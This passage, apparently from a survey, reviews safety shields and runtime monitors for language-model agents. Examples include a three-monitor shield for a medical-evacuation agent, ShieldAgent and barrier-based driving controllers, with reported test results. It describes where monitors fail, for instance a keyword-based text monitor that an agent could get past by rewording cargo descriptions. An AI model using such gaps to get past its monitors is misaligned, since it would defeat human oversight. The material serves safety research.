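| End the task | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At θ = 0.9, ending the task cut unsafe runs by 94 percent, but about 87 percent of runs ended with neither a violation nor a finished task. Warning the model gave a better balance, with fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than ending the task at θ = 0.5. But it is a weak form of shielding, because the shield never overrides the action and the model may ignore the warning.

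The probabilities, such as an estimated 86 percent chance of staying safe, are best read as rough scores because they come from so few runs. The researchers used 30 runs each for driving and household tasks. They calculate that to be 95 percent confident that an estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth, between 185 and 1,016 runs would be enough for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. They describe their aim as testing for useful warnings rather than certifying the model.

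Some errors would remain even with more runs, because a Markov chain gives the same forecast for any two runs in the same state, regardless of how they reached it. If the history matters, an engineer has to notice that and add the relevant history to the state, as with the countdown for the yellow light.

### Monitors with memory

Some violations exist only in the history. Kekatos and colleagues describe an agent that helps to plan medical evacuations. Under the laws of war, an aircraft that displays the protective medical marking may not carry anything outside its medical function. The agent makes four tool calls:

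| Call | Why it is allowed on its own | What a monitor can record |
|---|---|---|
| Request the medical marking for an aircraft | Evacuation flights may use it | The marking is in force |
| Plan a route across the front line | A protected flight may cross | The route leaves friendly airspace |
| Amend the cargo list | Aircraft may carry supplies | The free text mentions ammunition, although the cargo field still reads "cargo" |
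| Cross the front line | A protected flight may cross | – |

The fourth call completes the violation, because an aircraft carrying ammunition is crossing the line under a medical emblem. A shield that checks only this call classifies it as a lawful crossing by a marked medical aircraft. To refuse the call, the shield has to store the earlier marking, track the aircraft's location and process the text of the cargo list.

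Kekatos and colleagues divide this work among three monitors, which all receive the same log of tool calls and results. When the agent proposes a call, the shield first applies it to a copy of the simulated world. The monitors then judge the result:

- The *text monitor* runs first. It identifies records that contain patients' details and cargo that is not medical, which the other two need to know.
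- The *place monitor* checks where things are and where they could go.
- The *time monitor* checks what has already happened and how long ago. For instance, an aircraft may launch only if it has received clearance within a set period.

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. "Presumably" means the judgement rests on a rough test, such as checking a text field for suspicious words. The shield acts on the worst verdict from the three monitors. By default, it refuses definite violations and refers presumed ones to a person, but in its precautionary setting it refuses both. The shield applies the call to the main simulation only if the call passes.

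Most crossings of the front line are lawful, so if the place monitor reported a violation at every crossing, taking the worst verdict would flag the lawful ones too. The rule about the medical marking therefore has a *guard*, a condition that must be true for the rule to apply. Once the aircraft is across the line, the guard is true and the shield uses the time and text monitors to check the marking and the cargo.

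The place monitor uses a single map for terrain and computer networks. A landing zone must be at least 4 kilometres from a threat, unless hills shelter it. In one example, the monitor rejects a zone 3 kilometres from a threat but accepts another at 2.5 kilometres, because the only path from the threat to the second zone runs through sheltering terrain. In networks, the monitor follows open data channels the same way it follows paths across terrain. If a new channel would connect a patient's record to an organisation that is not allowed to have it, the shield blocks the channel before the record moves.

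The place monitor is separate because of this search. The data may pass through any number of computers, and Kekatos and colleagues prove that no single formula in the logic of their time monitor can describe such routes for networks of every size. An engineer could list all the routes in advance for a small network that never changes, but the agent can open new channels during the mission.

#### Full and partial monitoring

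The researchers tested whether the shield needs all three monitors. They wrote nine sequences of calls that end in a violation and nine harmless ones, then ran the shield with some monitors switched off.

| Monitors in use | Violations that got through | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Place only | 78% | 0% |
| Time only | 78% | 0% |
| Text only | 78% | 0% |
| Place and time | 56% | 0% |
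| Time and text | 44% | 0% |
| Place and text | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default setting | 11% | 0% |
| All three, precautionary setting | 0% | 0% |
| Single-call check | 67% | 33% |

Part of the gap between full and partial monitoring arises because the place and time monitors rely on the text monitor for labels that show which records to protect. When the researchers gave these two monitors correct labels from another source, the share of violations that got through fell from 56 to 33 percent. Labels could not help with the ammunition, which appears only in the free text, or with a summary the agent wrote during the run, which was supposed to be anonymous but still identified patients.

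The single-call check in the last row is the researchers' own imitation of an AgentSpec rule. It blocks every attempt to release, move or delete a record with patients' details. Because it ignores earlier actions, it cannot check whether a commander has authorised the release or whether another copy of the record survives, so it both misses violations and blocks legitimate work. The comparison slightly understates what AgentSpec can do, because a condition in that language can be an ordinary program that receives the whole run so far. A developer could therefore write a condition that looks up an earlier authorisation, but AgentSpec has no special support for this, so they would have to write the history tracking by hand.

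Nine attacks are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Although none got through, the true rate could be as high as 30 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The researchers therefore generated 400 random variations, changing distances, delays, authorisations and the order of irrelevant calls. The full shield again made no mistakes, which puts the upper limit for missed violations at 1.8 percent. Single monitors missed 71 to 85 percent of violations, and the best pair missed 28 percent.

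The variations also exposed a bug. The shield refused all 33 harmless runs in which a commander had authorised a new data channel, because two parts of the program used different names for the authorisation. The hand-written attack on data channels contained no authorisation, so it could not reveal the bug. The researchers fixed the bug before obtaining the figures above.

All the variations come from seven patterns that the researchers designed around their own rules, which they acknowledge favors the shield. The text monitor is the weakest part. It looks for words from a fixed list, so an agent that described the ammunition in other terms would get past it. The time monitor has better support, because an independent program called MonPoly flagged the same six moments in the hand-written evacuation runs. Each call takes about 5 millionths of a second, so speed is not an obstacle.

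### Extracting the rules from policy documents

People wrote the rules in most of these tests, which is laborious when the source is a long law or a company handbook. A language model can write the rules instead. OpenAI's o1 produced AgentSpec rules that prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses language models both to write the rules and to check them.

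GPT-4o extracts each requirement from the policy documents and translates it into temporal logic. It then revises vague rules, merges duplicates and sorts the rules by the type of action they concern. When a web agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules, and a language model plans how to establish the facts, for example by searching the agent's earlier steps. A program then checks the rules against those facts.

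To make its final decision, ShieldAgent weights each rule by importance and compares how well the rules fit the situation with and without the action. Chen and colleagues chose this design because some extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false alarms. Under this design, an action can break a low-weight rule and still go ahead.

To test ShieldAgent, researchers attacked a web agent, recorded about 3,000 runs and had people label the violations. ShieldAgent identified 90.1 percent of the violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of the safe runs. GPT-4o, checking the rules one by one, found about 72 percent and wrongly flagged about 17 percent. ShieldAgent needed more than 30 seconds per run, so it would suit online shopping better than tasks that need split-second decisions, such as driving.

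These figures describe recorded runs, in which the monitor's verdicts cannot change what the agent does. If the monitor rejects the fourth step, the fifth step stays as recorded. The figures therefore cannot show whether the agent would have obeyed, tried to do the same thing another way or given up, or whether a false alarm would have disrupted a harmless task. A verdict on a whole run may also count as correct when it comes after the harmful step.

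Small error rates can also add up when the shield checks every step. If a monitor wrongly rejects 4.8 percent of safe actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of 20 safe steps is 1 − 0.952²⁰, or about 63 percent. Whether a false alarm makes the task fail depends on how the agent responds, which only a closed-loop test can measure. Kekatos and colleagues ran one in addition to their fixed sequences, and about four in five runs with a refusal still ended in a permitted delivery.

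Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent check a web agent's steps and give the agent feedback as it worked. They measured the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with the policies. With the shield, this share rose from 47 to 65 percent on a shopping site, from 68 to 81 percent on a map site, and from 23 to 51 percent on GitLab, a site for software projects. Even with the shield, about half of the completed GitLab tasks broke a policy, more than one would expect from the 90.1 percent figure. The measure leaves out unfinished tasks, so it also doesn't show how much work the shield prevented.

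## Limiting driving decisions with a model of the vehicle

A fixed following distance, like the 10 metres in the AgentSpec rule, cannot suit every speed, set of brakes and road surface. Control engineers therefore build shields around a mathematical model of the vehicle. The language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as moving to the left lane. A controller uses the vehicle model to calculate the steering and braking, and to determine whether the car may carry out the manoeuvre.

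The argument for this division is that language models contain a lot of knowledge about traffic but are unreliable with exact quantities. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) note in *SanDRA* that language models that write out a car's path themselves often produce one that no car could follow. A car's motion follows well-known equations, and a controller can solve them many times in the second or more that a large language model needs for one answer.

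*LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this view. OpenAI's GPT-4o drove through congested three-lane traffic in a simulator. Its prompt described a passenger in a hurry and included an instruction to keep a safe distance from other vehicles. In one version, GPT-4o chose the lane and when to speed up or slow down, and a simple controller carried out its decisions. Only 4 of 30 runs ended without a collision, and the car often hit the vehicle ahead. In another version, GPT-4o chose only the lane, while a controller with a vehicle model handled speed and distance and could block a lane change. None of the 30 runs had a collision.

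The second controller corrected only 9 of GPT-4o's 133 lane changes, so those corrections can explain at most 9 of the 26 additional successes. Most of the improvement must have come from no longer letting GPT-4o control speed and distance.

A language model can also avoid collisions by driving too cautiously. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 controlled a car by itself on a simulated highway and succeeded in 91 percent of runs, but it never changed lanes and its speed score was only 0.07. Its prompt also listed the time to collision in each lane, so the model did not have to calculate it.

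### Model predictive control

The controller in these systems usually relies on *model predictive control* (MPC), which makes a short plan and keeps revising it. At each step, the controller:

1. measures the car's position and speed and predicts where the other vehicles will go;
2. searches for the best sequence of steering and acceleration commands, using the vehicle model to predict the result of each sequence;
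3. rules out any sequence that breaks a constraint, such as a minimum gap or the edge of the road;
4. carries out only the first command, then plans again from new measurements.

The best plan is the one with the lowest total penalty, where the engineer assigns penalties to things like slow progress and jerky steering. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller whose plans each cover 2 seconds, in ten steps of 0.2 seconds.

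When no sequence satisfies the constraints, the problem is *infeasible*, and a shield can treat this as a warning. *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that did this. Every five control steps, GPT-4 received a written description of the traffic and chose a lane. The controller then looked for a safe path in that lane, and the result went back into the prompt. If there was no safe path, GPT-4 had to choose again. If no choice worked, the car stayed in its lane and braked.

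GPT-4's choice also simplified the controller's task. Choosing a lane and planning a path at the same time is a much harder mathematical problem, and the researchers found that it often had no solution.

The tests were very small. In five runs of 300 steps, the car had no collisions, while an earlier language-model driver called DriveLikeAHuman crashed in four of its five runs. In a second test, on lane changes, a more elaborate version had no collisions in 17 runs, while DriveLikeAHuman had a collision rate of 47.1 percent. With only 17 runs, the more elaborate version's true collision rate could still be as high as 16 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Its collision rate rose to 23.1 percent without the emergency braking, so GPT-4's choices were not safe enough on their own. The study now matters mainly because it introduced a design that later work has refined.

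### Limiting how fast the gap shrinks

A plan that covers 2 seconds can miss a crash that is 3 seconds away, just as the one-step check in the earlier stopping-distance example missed the obstacle. One remedy is a *control barrier condition*, which makes the car slow down while it still has room. Let h be the gap beyond the minimum gap. The condition for each step is:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

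The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the share of the spare gap that the car may use up in one step.

Suppose the gap is 20 metres, the minimum is 5 metres and γ is 0.3. Then h is 15 now and must be at least 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 after the step, so the gap must be at least 15.5 metres. It may shrink by at most 4.5 metres. A proposal that closes 7 metres would leave h at 8, so the shield reduces it to the nearest allowed action, which closes 4.5 metres. If the car uses its full allowance every time, the next steps look like this:

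| Step | Gap | Spare gap (h) | Most the gap may shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 m | 15.0 m | 4.5 m |
| 1 | 15.5 m | 10.5 m | 3.2 m |
| 2 | 12.4 m | 7.4 m | 2.2 m |
| 3 | 10.1 m | 5.1 m | 1.5 m |

The gap approaches 5 metres but never falls below it. A smaller γ makes the car slow down earlier, while γ = 1 would let it use all 15 metres at once.

Whether the car can satisfy the condition depends on how hard it can brake. Suppose that the vehicle ahead is stationary, each step lasts one second and the car can brake at 5 m/s². At 7 m/s, the car covers 4.5 metres during a second of full braking, which is the most the condition allows. At 10 m/s, it covers 7.5 metres, so no action satisfies the condition. The car is still not in danger, because it can stop within 10 metres, with another 10 metres to spare.

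A high γ can cause the opposite problem. Setting γ = 0.8 lets the gap shrink by 12 metres, so the car is allowed to keep driving at 10 m/s for another second. It then has 10 metres left and needs all of them to stop, so it cannot avoid breaking the 5-metre minimum.

The formal definition of a *control barrier function* excludes such cases by requiring that there is always an action that satisfies the condition. For a car with limited brakes, the gap alone does not meet this requirement. Shu and colleagues therefore also subtract an amount proportional to the car's speed when they compute h. This helps, but stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, not in proportion to it.

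The guarantee, like that of a synthesized shield, depends on assumptions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, assumes specified operating conditions and a maximum speed.

### What slack does to the guarantee

If no action satisfies the condition, the controller has no plan to carry out. Engineers often avoid this with a *slack term*, which lets the controller break the condition by some amount for a penalty. In the example with γ = 0.3, the car at 10 m/s would brake fully and use 3 metres of slack, because full braking closes the gap by 7.5 metres and the condition allows 4.5.

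With slack, the controller can still act in an emergency, but the condition no longer guarantees safety because the optimal plan may break the minimum gap. If the penalty for slack is too low, the controller may even use slack to gain speed when a fully compliant action exists. The controller of Atsuta and colleagues has a similar weakness because its solver cannot enforce strict limits, so it adds a large penalty for breaking them.

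### The LA-RL experiment

Shu and colleagues trained LA-RL's shielded policy by reinforcement learning with guidance from a language model, rather than prompting a ready-made language model to drive. The language model they used, SmolLM2, has only 135 million parameters. It processes a text description of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and a small added network turns its internal output into probabilities for three actions: move left, stay in lane or move right.

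Training adjusted this network and the last layer of SmolLM2 over 40,000 simulated steps. It rewarded speed, overtaking and lane changes, and penalised collisions and close approaches. The safety layer converts the chosen action into steering and acceleration, using model predictive control (MPC) with barrier conditions for vehicles ahead and alongside. These conditions include slack, which allows them to be relaxed.

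The main test used a three-lane highway with three levels of traffic, and each method drove 100 runs of 60 seconds at each level. These are the success rates:

| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, reinforcement learning | 67% | 24% | 7% |
| PPO, reinforcement learning | 60% | 12% | 5% |
| PPO with an attention network | 94% | 22% | 2% |
| SO-DM, planner without slack | 32% | 3% | 0% |
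| DRB-FSM, planner without slack | 29% | 10% | 2% |
| LA-RL | 100% | 98% | 84% |

Shu and colleagues count a run as a success unless the vehicle collides or the method fails to find a solution at some point. They report no separate collision rate, so the table only shows that LA-RL collided in at most 0, 2 and 16 percent of runs. This definition also favors planners with slack, since a planner without it can fail merely because its equations have no solution. The researchers give this as one reason for the poor results of SO-DM and DRB-FSM.

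In three harder settings with four or five lanes, LA-RL had success rates of 97.5, 92.5 and 80 percent. Hybrid-Driving, the best of the earlier systems compared, reached 80, 72.5 and 45 percent. It combines a language model with driving rules and a knowledge graph.

When the researchers reduced the penalty on slack, LA-RL's success rates fell to 90, 87.5 and 77.5 percent, and its average speed rose slightly. These changes are in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 runs per setting. If so, the drops were three, two and one runs.

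The paper has "safety guarantees" in its title, but 16 of the 100 runs in dense traffic failed. The experiment also doesn't show how much the safety layer contributed, because the researchers varied only the reward and the penalty on slack. They did not test LA-RL without the layer, or replace SmolLM2 with an ordinary neural network while keeping the layer.

### Language models that choose the manoeuvre

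The study by Atsuta and colleagues is closer to the original idea, because GPT-4o made the lane decisions without any training for the task. If a lane change is not yet possible, their controller adjusts speed and steering to make it possible while keeping to the constraints of the current manoeuvre. If that takes too long, the controller returns to the current manoeuvre and reports the rejection to GPT-4o. Of the nine unsafe lane changes, the controller assisted seven and rejected two.

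The researchers then removed the instruction about safe distances from the prompt. The controller now had to assist 52 of 158 lane changes, but all 30 runs again ended without a collision. The shield's results therefore did not depend on a carefully written prompt. Thirty runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 10 percent. The simulator also paused while GPT-4o worked on each answer, so the test did not show how the system copes with sudden changes during that delay.

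*SanDRA* checks manoeuvres more thoroughly. A language model ranks several manoeuvres from best to worst, and a program translates each into temporal logic and combines it with traffic rules. *Reachability analysis* then computes the set of states the car could reach while it follows the manoeuvre, obeys the rules and avoids the predicted positions of other vehicles. If this set becomes empty at any point in the planning period, the shield rejects the manoeuvre and checks the next one. If it rejects them all, the car follows a prepared fail-safe path.

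Computing the exact set is generally infeasible, so *SanDRA* uses a slightly larger one that contains it. If this larger set is empty, the manoeuvre is impossible, but a safe path may not exist even when the set is not empty. Lin and colleagues also state that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts other traffic.

In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote different barrier functions for the same lane-keeping requirement, and the simulated car followed the same path with each. This suggests that the exact form of the function matters little for that task, though lane keeping is simpler than driving among other vehicles.

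### When the vehicle model is wrong

A controller can satisfy all its constraints and still lose control of the car if its vehicle model assumes too much grip. A car travelling at 10 m/s can stop in about 6 metres on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but needs about 25 metres on snow, with a coefficient of 0.2.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply this missing information. Every two seconds, the model, a version of Qwen3-VL, classifies the road surface, weather and lighting from a camera image, but it does not choose manoeuvres. A table converts its labels into values for grip and visibility, which set the limits for a model predictive controller that runs 20 times per second.

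In the main test, a vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop. The system succeeded in all 54 runs, across dry, wet and snowy conditions. The same controller with its limits fixed for dry roads and clear visibility succeeded in every dry run but only half of the snow runs. It kept enough distance from the vehicle ahead, but braked and steered too hard for the snow and slid out of its lane.

This design improves the vehicle model but makes the limits depend on a language model's judgement. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on images from the same simulator, which raised its accuracy at identifying road surfaces from 84.5 to 99.4 percent. If the remaining errors were independent, updating every two seconds would still produce a wrong surface label about every six minutes. Not every error is dangerous, but a car that mistook snow for dry asphalt would drive on snow with the limits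 for dry asphalt until the next correct label.

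## Shields learned from simulated outcomes

A controller with a vehicle model needs equations for how the car moves and correct values for parameters such as grip. Most tasks that people give to language models have no such equations. For example, nobody can write a formula for how a website responds to every click. Another way to build a shield is to let a program try actions in a simulator and learn which situations end in failure no matter what it does next.

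In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya and colleagues support this method by arguing that an agent causes harm through a sequence of actions and their consequences, so a classifier applied to one action at a time will miss much of it. Running the actions in a simulator shows the consequences, which a person labeling examples would otherwise have to work out for each one.

The method also requires less work from the engineer than writing rules does. The engineer has to define failure as something measurable, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, but does not have to work out the following distance or turning point that would prevent it. The same training produces both the monitor and the fallback policy, so the monitor can learn to raise the alarm while that fallback policy still has time to act. The shield reads the same text as the task policy, so it needs no sensors of its own.

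### The safety value

The failure margin describes only the present moment. To look ahead, Pandya and colleagues use the *safety value*, the worst margin the car will reach from now on if it steers as well as possible to avoid failure.

Suppose the car can take two paths, with these margins in metres:

| Path | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
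| Right | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | – | −0.1 |

The left path passes within 0.3 metres of an obstacle and clears it. The right path hits the obstacle at step 2. If these are the only paths, the safety value is 0.3, the better of the two results, and the car is in the safe set. If something blocked the left path, the value would drop to −0.1 and the car could not avoid a collision, even though it would still be 2 metres from the nearest obstacle.

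In symbols, where s is the current state and sₜ is the state t steps later:

V(s) = max over policies [ min over t ≥ 0 of margin(sₜ) ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a car that kept 2 metres clear for a hundred steps and then crashed could score higher than one that squeezed through a narrow gap and survived. Taking the minimum reward over time avoids this problem, because safe driving at other steps can't make up for a crash.

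To judge a proposed action a, the shield needs a value for that action, written Q(s, a). This is the smaller of two numbers: the margin right after the action and the safety value of the state it leads to. In the example, steering left has a value of min(0.8, 0.3) = 0.3, and steering right has a value of min(0.6, −0.1) = −0.1. These numbers supply all the parts of a shield:

- The monitor's score for a proposal is its value Q(s, a).
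- The fallback policy picks the action with the highest value.
- The switching rule accepts a proposal if its value is above zero.

The shield steers left if the task policy proposes right, but does nothing if the policy proposes left, even though the car will then pass only 30 centimetres from the obstacle. If the values are exact, this shield is what control engineers call least restrictive.

### Learning the value by trial and error

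When a system has few variables, a program can compute the value almost exactly. It lays a grid over all possible states and works backwards from failure, much as a synthesis program does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the limit of this method at six continuous variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six.

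The simulated car has only three variables, two for its position and one for its heading, so a grid would work. A shield that reads text has a much larger input, because the language model in this experiment converts each description of the scene into 370 lists of 1,024 numbers. No grid can cover an input that large, so the program has to estimate the values from experience.

After each simulated action, the program moves its estimate for that action towards a target:

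target = (1 − γ) × next margin + γ × min(next margin, best next value)

The "best next value" is the highest current estimate among the actions available in the next state. The *discount factor* γ is 0.99 here and has nothing to do with the γ in the barrier condition. Suppose the next margin is 0.5 and the best next value is −0.2:

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × min(0.5, −0.2) = 0.005 − 0.198 = −0.193

The car is still half a metre clear after the action, but according to the current estimates it will crash later whatever it does, so the action gets a negative value. By repeating this update over many runs, the program gradually assigns low values to the earlier actions that made a crash unavoidable.

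The first term, with a weight of only 0.01, keeps the estimates from getting stuck. Suppose the margin at some position stays at 0.5 forever, but an early estimate has wrongly set the value at −5. Without discounting, the next estimate would be min(0.5, −5) = −5, so the error would never shrink. With γ = 0.99, the next estimate is −4.945, and each further update removes 1 percent of the remaining error, so the value approaches 0.5. Such an update is called a *contraction*. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates lead to it from any starting point. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with introducing this discounted version in 2019, which made it possible to work on problems too large for a grid.

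Discounting also makes distant failures look less serious. Take a car that stays 2 metres clear of everything for several steps but cannot avoid a final collision with a margin of −0.1. One step before the collision, the value is −0.1. Each step further back shrinks the value by 1 percent and adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02:

| Steps before the collision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
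| Discounted value | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.058 | −0.038 | −0.017 | +0.003 |

Six steps before the collision, the value is positive, so the shield would accept the action even though the car can no longer avoid the crash. With a γ closer to 1, the shield would detect such collisions earlier, but wrong estimates would take longer to fade.

In the driving test, Pandya and colleagues used a related "reach-avoid" method, which also accounts for whether the car can still reach its goal. If the shield only had to avoid failure, the car could circle forever without hitting anything or ever reaching its goal, because its turning circle is 24 metres across and the track is 60 metres wide.

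### Turning a language model into a shield

The shield, which Pandya and colleagues call ReGuard, is a modified version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters. To write, a language model gives a score to every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Normally, a high score means that the token is likely to come next. The researchers trained the model so that its scores represent safety values instead.

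In the driving prompt, A stands for steering right, B for straight and C for left. Suppose ReGuard scores A at −0.19, B at 0.05 and C at 0.30. If the task policy proposes B, the shield allows it, but if the policy proposes A, the shield replaces it with C. The same model thus reads the scene once to both check the proposed action and choose the fallback.

Training used LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. ReGuard learned by driving the simulated car. At first it chose 95 percent of its actions at random, to explore, and this share gradually fell to 5 percent. A slightly outdated copy of the added weights supplied the "best next value" in each target, because training can become unstable when the targets come from the same weights that are being updated. The 400,000 iterations took 66 hours on one consumer graphics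 card.

Using text required three further changes.

#### A smaller vocabulary

The model has 128,256 tokens to choose from, and almost all of them make no sense as an answer. Developers who train chatbots by reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for departing too far from the original model's wording. That penalty would have shifted ReGuard's scores, which matters because the shield depends on whether a score is above or below zero. The researchers instead limited the choice to the smallest set of tokens that together account for 90 percent of the original model's probability.

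This limit could also exclude the only safe answer. If the original model gave 60 percent to straight, 33 percent to right and 7 percent to left, the set would contain only straight and right. The fallback policy could not steer left in that scene, however high the safety value of steering left.

#### Margins at the end of an answer

An answer can contain many tokens, but the simulated world changes only once the answer is complete. The researchers assign the new margin to the token that marks the end of the answer, and every earlier token gets the margin of the state in which the answer began. They apply no discount between tokens, so a danger does not look more distant when the answer is longer. These rules matter only for longer text, and in the driving test each answer is a single letter.

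#### Blended scores

A model trained only for safety tends to produce gibberish when it has to write whole sentences. At run time, the researchers therefore add the two kinds of score together:

blended score = original score + β × safety value

The original scores are usually between 20 and 30, while the safety values are around 0.5 to 1, so the researchers set β to 38 to bring the two to a similar scale. Suppose the original model scores one word at 25 and another at 24, with safety values of 0.5 and 0.6. The blended scores are 25 + 19 = 44 and 24 + 22.8 = 46.8. If these were the only two options, blending would raise the probability of choosing the second word from about 27 percent to about 94 percent.

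Pandya and colleagues used blending only in a separate test in which ReGuard advises a driver in full sentences.

### The driving test

The car in the test cannot brake, so it can avoid obstacles only by steering. Each turn changes its heading by about 24 degrees. At the scale used in the prompt, the two obstacles are circles 20 metres across, so each blocks a third of the track's width. Reaching a goal 90 metres away takes at least 18 decisions.

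In the results below, each shield's fallback policy chose every action, and there was no task policy to correct. The version of the paper published at IASEAI'26, a conference on safe and ethical AI, has the same figures as the preprint.

| Shield | What it read | What it learned from | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | The car's exact state | Simulated outcomes | 85.2% | 13.2% |
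| Myopic-Privileged | Text | Whether each answer matched the privileged shield's | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | Text | Simulated outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic-Realistic | Text | A language model's opinion of each answer | 44.4% | 55.6% |

ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of the shield that had the exact state, which suggests that a text description is enough to learn most of the task. The best untrained general model succeeded in 39.5 percent of runs.

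The comparison between ReGuard and Myopic-Realistic is the best evidence for learning from outcomes. Both started from the same Llama model and received the same text as input. To train Myopic-Realistic, the researchers prompted a language model to judge whether each choice would keep the car safe and allow it to reach the goal, and used its preference for "yes" over "no" as the reward. The reward therefore depended on predictions of consequences that the simulator could have computed. Myopic-Realistic's success rate was 33 percentage points lower than ReGuard's.

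The result for Myopic-Privileged is harder to reconcile with the argument, because this shield drove better than ReGuard without learning from the outcomes of its own actions. It learned to copy the letters the privileged shield would have chosen. Training took 1 hour for the privileged shield and 16 hours for Myopic-Privileged, compared with 66 hours for ReGuard.

Pandya and colleagues call this set-up highly unrealistic because a developer will rarely have perfect labels. But a developer who can train ReGuard has a simulator that computes the failure margin from the true state, which is three numbers in the driving task. For that task, training an expert on those numbers and having a language model copy it looks like the better way to get a fallback policy. ReGuard's method has a clearer advantage when nobody can build such an expert, for example because the relevant state of a website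 is too large or partly hidden.

The copied letters also cannot serve as a monitor, because they give only the best action in each scene. A shield needs values that show whether other actions would also have been safe. The privileged shield's training produced those values, so a developer could have the language model copy them too, though the researchers did not test this.

### Dangerous actions that the monitor accepts

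ReGuard's monitor rarely rejects a safe action, but it accepts many dangerous ones. In these figures, "positive" again means safe:

| Measure | ReGuard | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.99 | The monitor accepts 99% of the actions from which ReGuard's own fallback policy would recover |
| True-negative rate | 0.56 | The monitor rejects 56% of the actions from which that fallback policy would fail, and accepts the other 44% |
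| False-negative rate | 0.01 | The monitor rejects 1% of the actions from which the best available fallback policy could recover |

The paper also reports a much better-looking figure, an *F1 score* of 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers compared ReGuard's judgement of each state with the privileged shield's. The F1 score combines the share of states the monitor calls safe that really are safe with the share of all safe states that it recognises.

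An F1 score can be high even when a monitor misses many dangerous actions, as long as such actions are rare. Suppose the task policy proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are safe, meaning ReGuard's fallback policy could recover from them. At the rates in the table, the monitor would accept 891 of the safe actions and 44 of the 100 dangerous ones, and its F1 score would be about 0.97.

The F1 score compares ReGuard with what the privileged shield could achieve, while the true-negative rate depends on what ReGuard's own fallback policy can achieve. When the privileged shield would avoid a crash but ReGuard would not, ReGuard's monitor tends to classify the situation as safe. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover.

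Part of the reason may be the training target, which assumes the car will take the best action at every later step. The program finds that action by picking the highest estimate, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is often too high. The researchers used double Q-learning, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

Because of these errors, the safety proof by Hsu and colleagues does not apply to ReGuard. The next check does not reliably correct a mistake either, because by then the car may be in a position from which ReGuard's fallback policy will crash. In that case, the car avoids a crash only if the task policy happens to steer better.

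One simple remedy is to intervene before the value reaches zero. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which concerns robots that learn from camera images, describes shields with a threshold the user can set above zero. A higher threshold would cause more false alarms, but ReGuard rejects so few safe actions that the increase would probably be acceptable.

### What the shield has to be given

Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, as is usual for systems based on deep learning. They suggest that developers could add a statistical guarantee after training, using methods such as conformal prediction. This method uses a finished model's errors on fresh examples to bound its future errors. They chose driving because engineers can compute a near-ideal shield for it and compare other shields with it, and they write that they do not want language models to drive cars.

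The ReGuard paper lists a fixed specification as a limitation, along with the need for a reliable simulator. ReGuard learns values for one definition of failure. If a user cares about a different kind of harm, the old values may be useless, and the developer has to write a new failure margin and train again. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tries to solve this problem with a shield that takes its safety constraint in words.

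The driving test also has only one layout. The privileged shield receives the car's position and heading but not the obstacles' locations, which works only if the obstacles are in the same places in every run. ReGuard's prompt does describe where the obstacles are, so ReGuard might cope with a new layout, but it could also have learned only this track during its 66 hours of practice. The success rate of 77.3 percent was measured on the same layout, so it is consistent with either possibility.

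Some developers try to train a simulator instead of building one by hand. *When World Models Lie* describes systems in which a *world model* learns to predict what will happen after each action. A classifier trained on images of failures supplies the margin, and the program then learns the safety value using the world model's predictions. Each learned part can introduce errors. If the world model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright, the safety value will be wrong too, even if the rest of the training works well.

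### Safety values for other language-model agents

Most language-model agents work with files, websites and business software. Researchers have begun to estimate future risk for these agents too, but they get the outcomes from different sources.

*JANUS* (2026) is broadly similar to ReGuard. It constructs simulated records of long tasks and uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model to predict delayed risks from the first part of a record. In tests on four sets of tasks, this model made attacks on agents less successful while largely preserving the agents' usefulness on harmless tasks. The model decides whether to intervene, whereas ReGuard's values also rank the alternatives.

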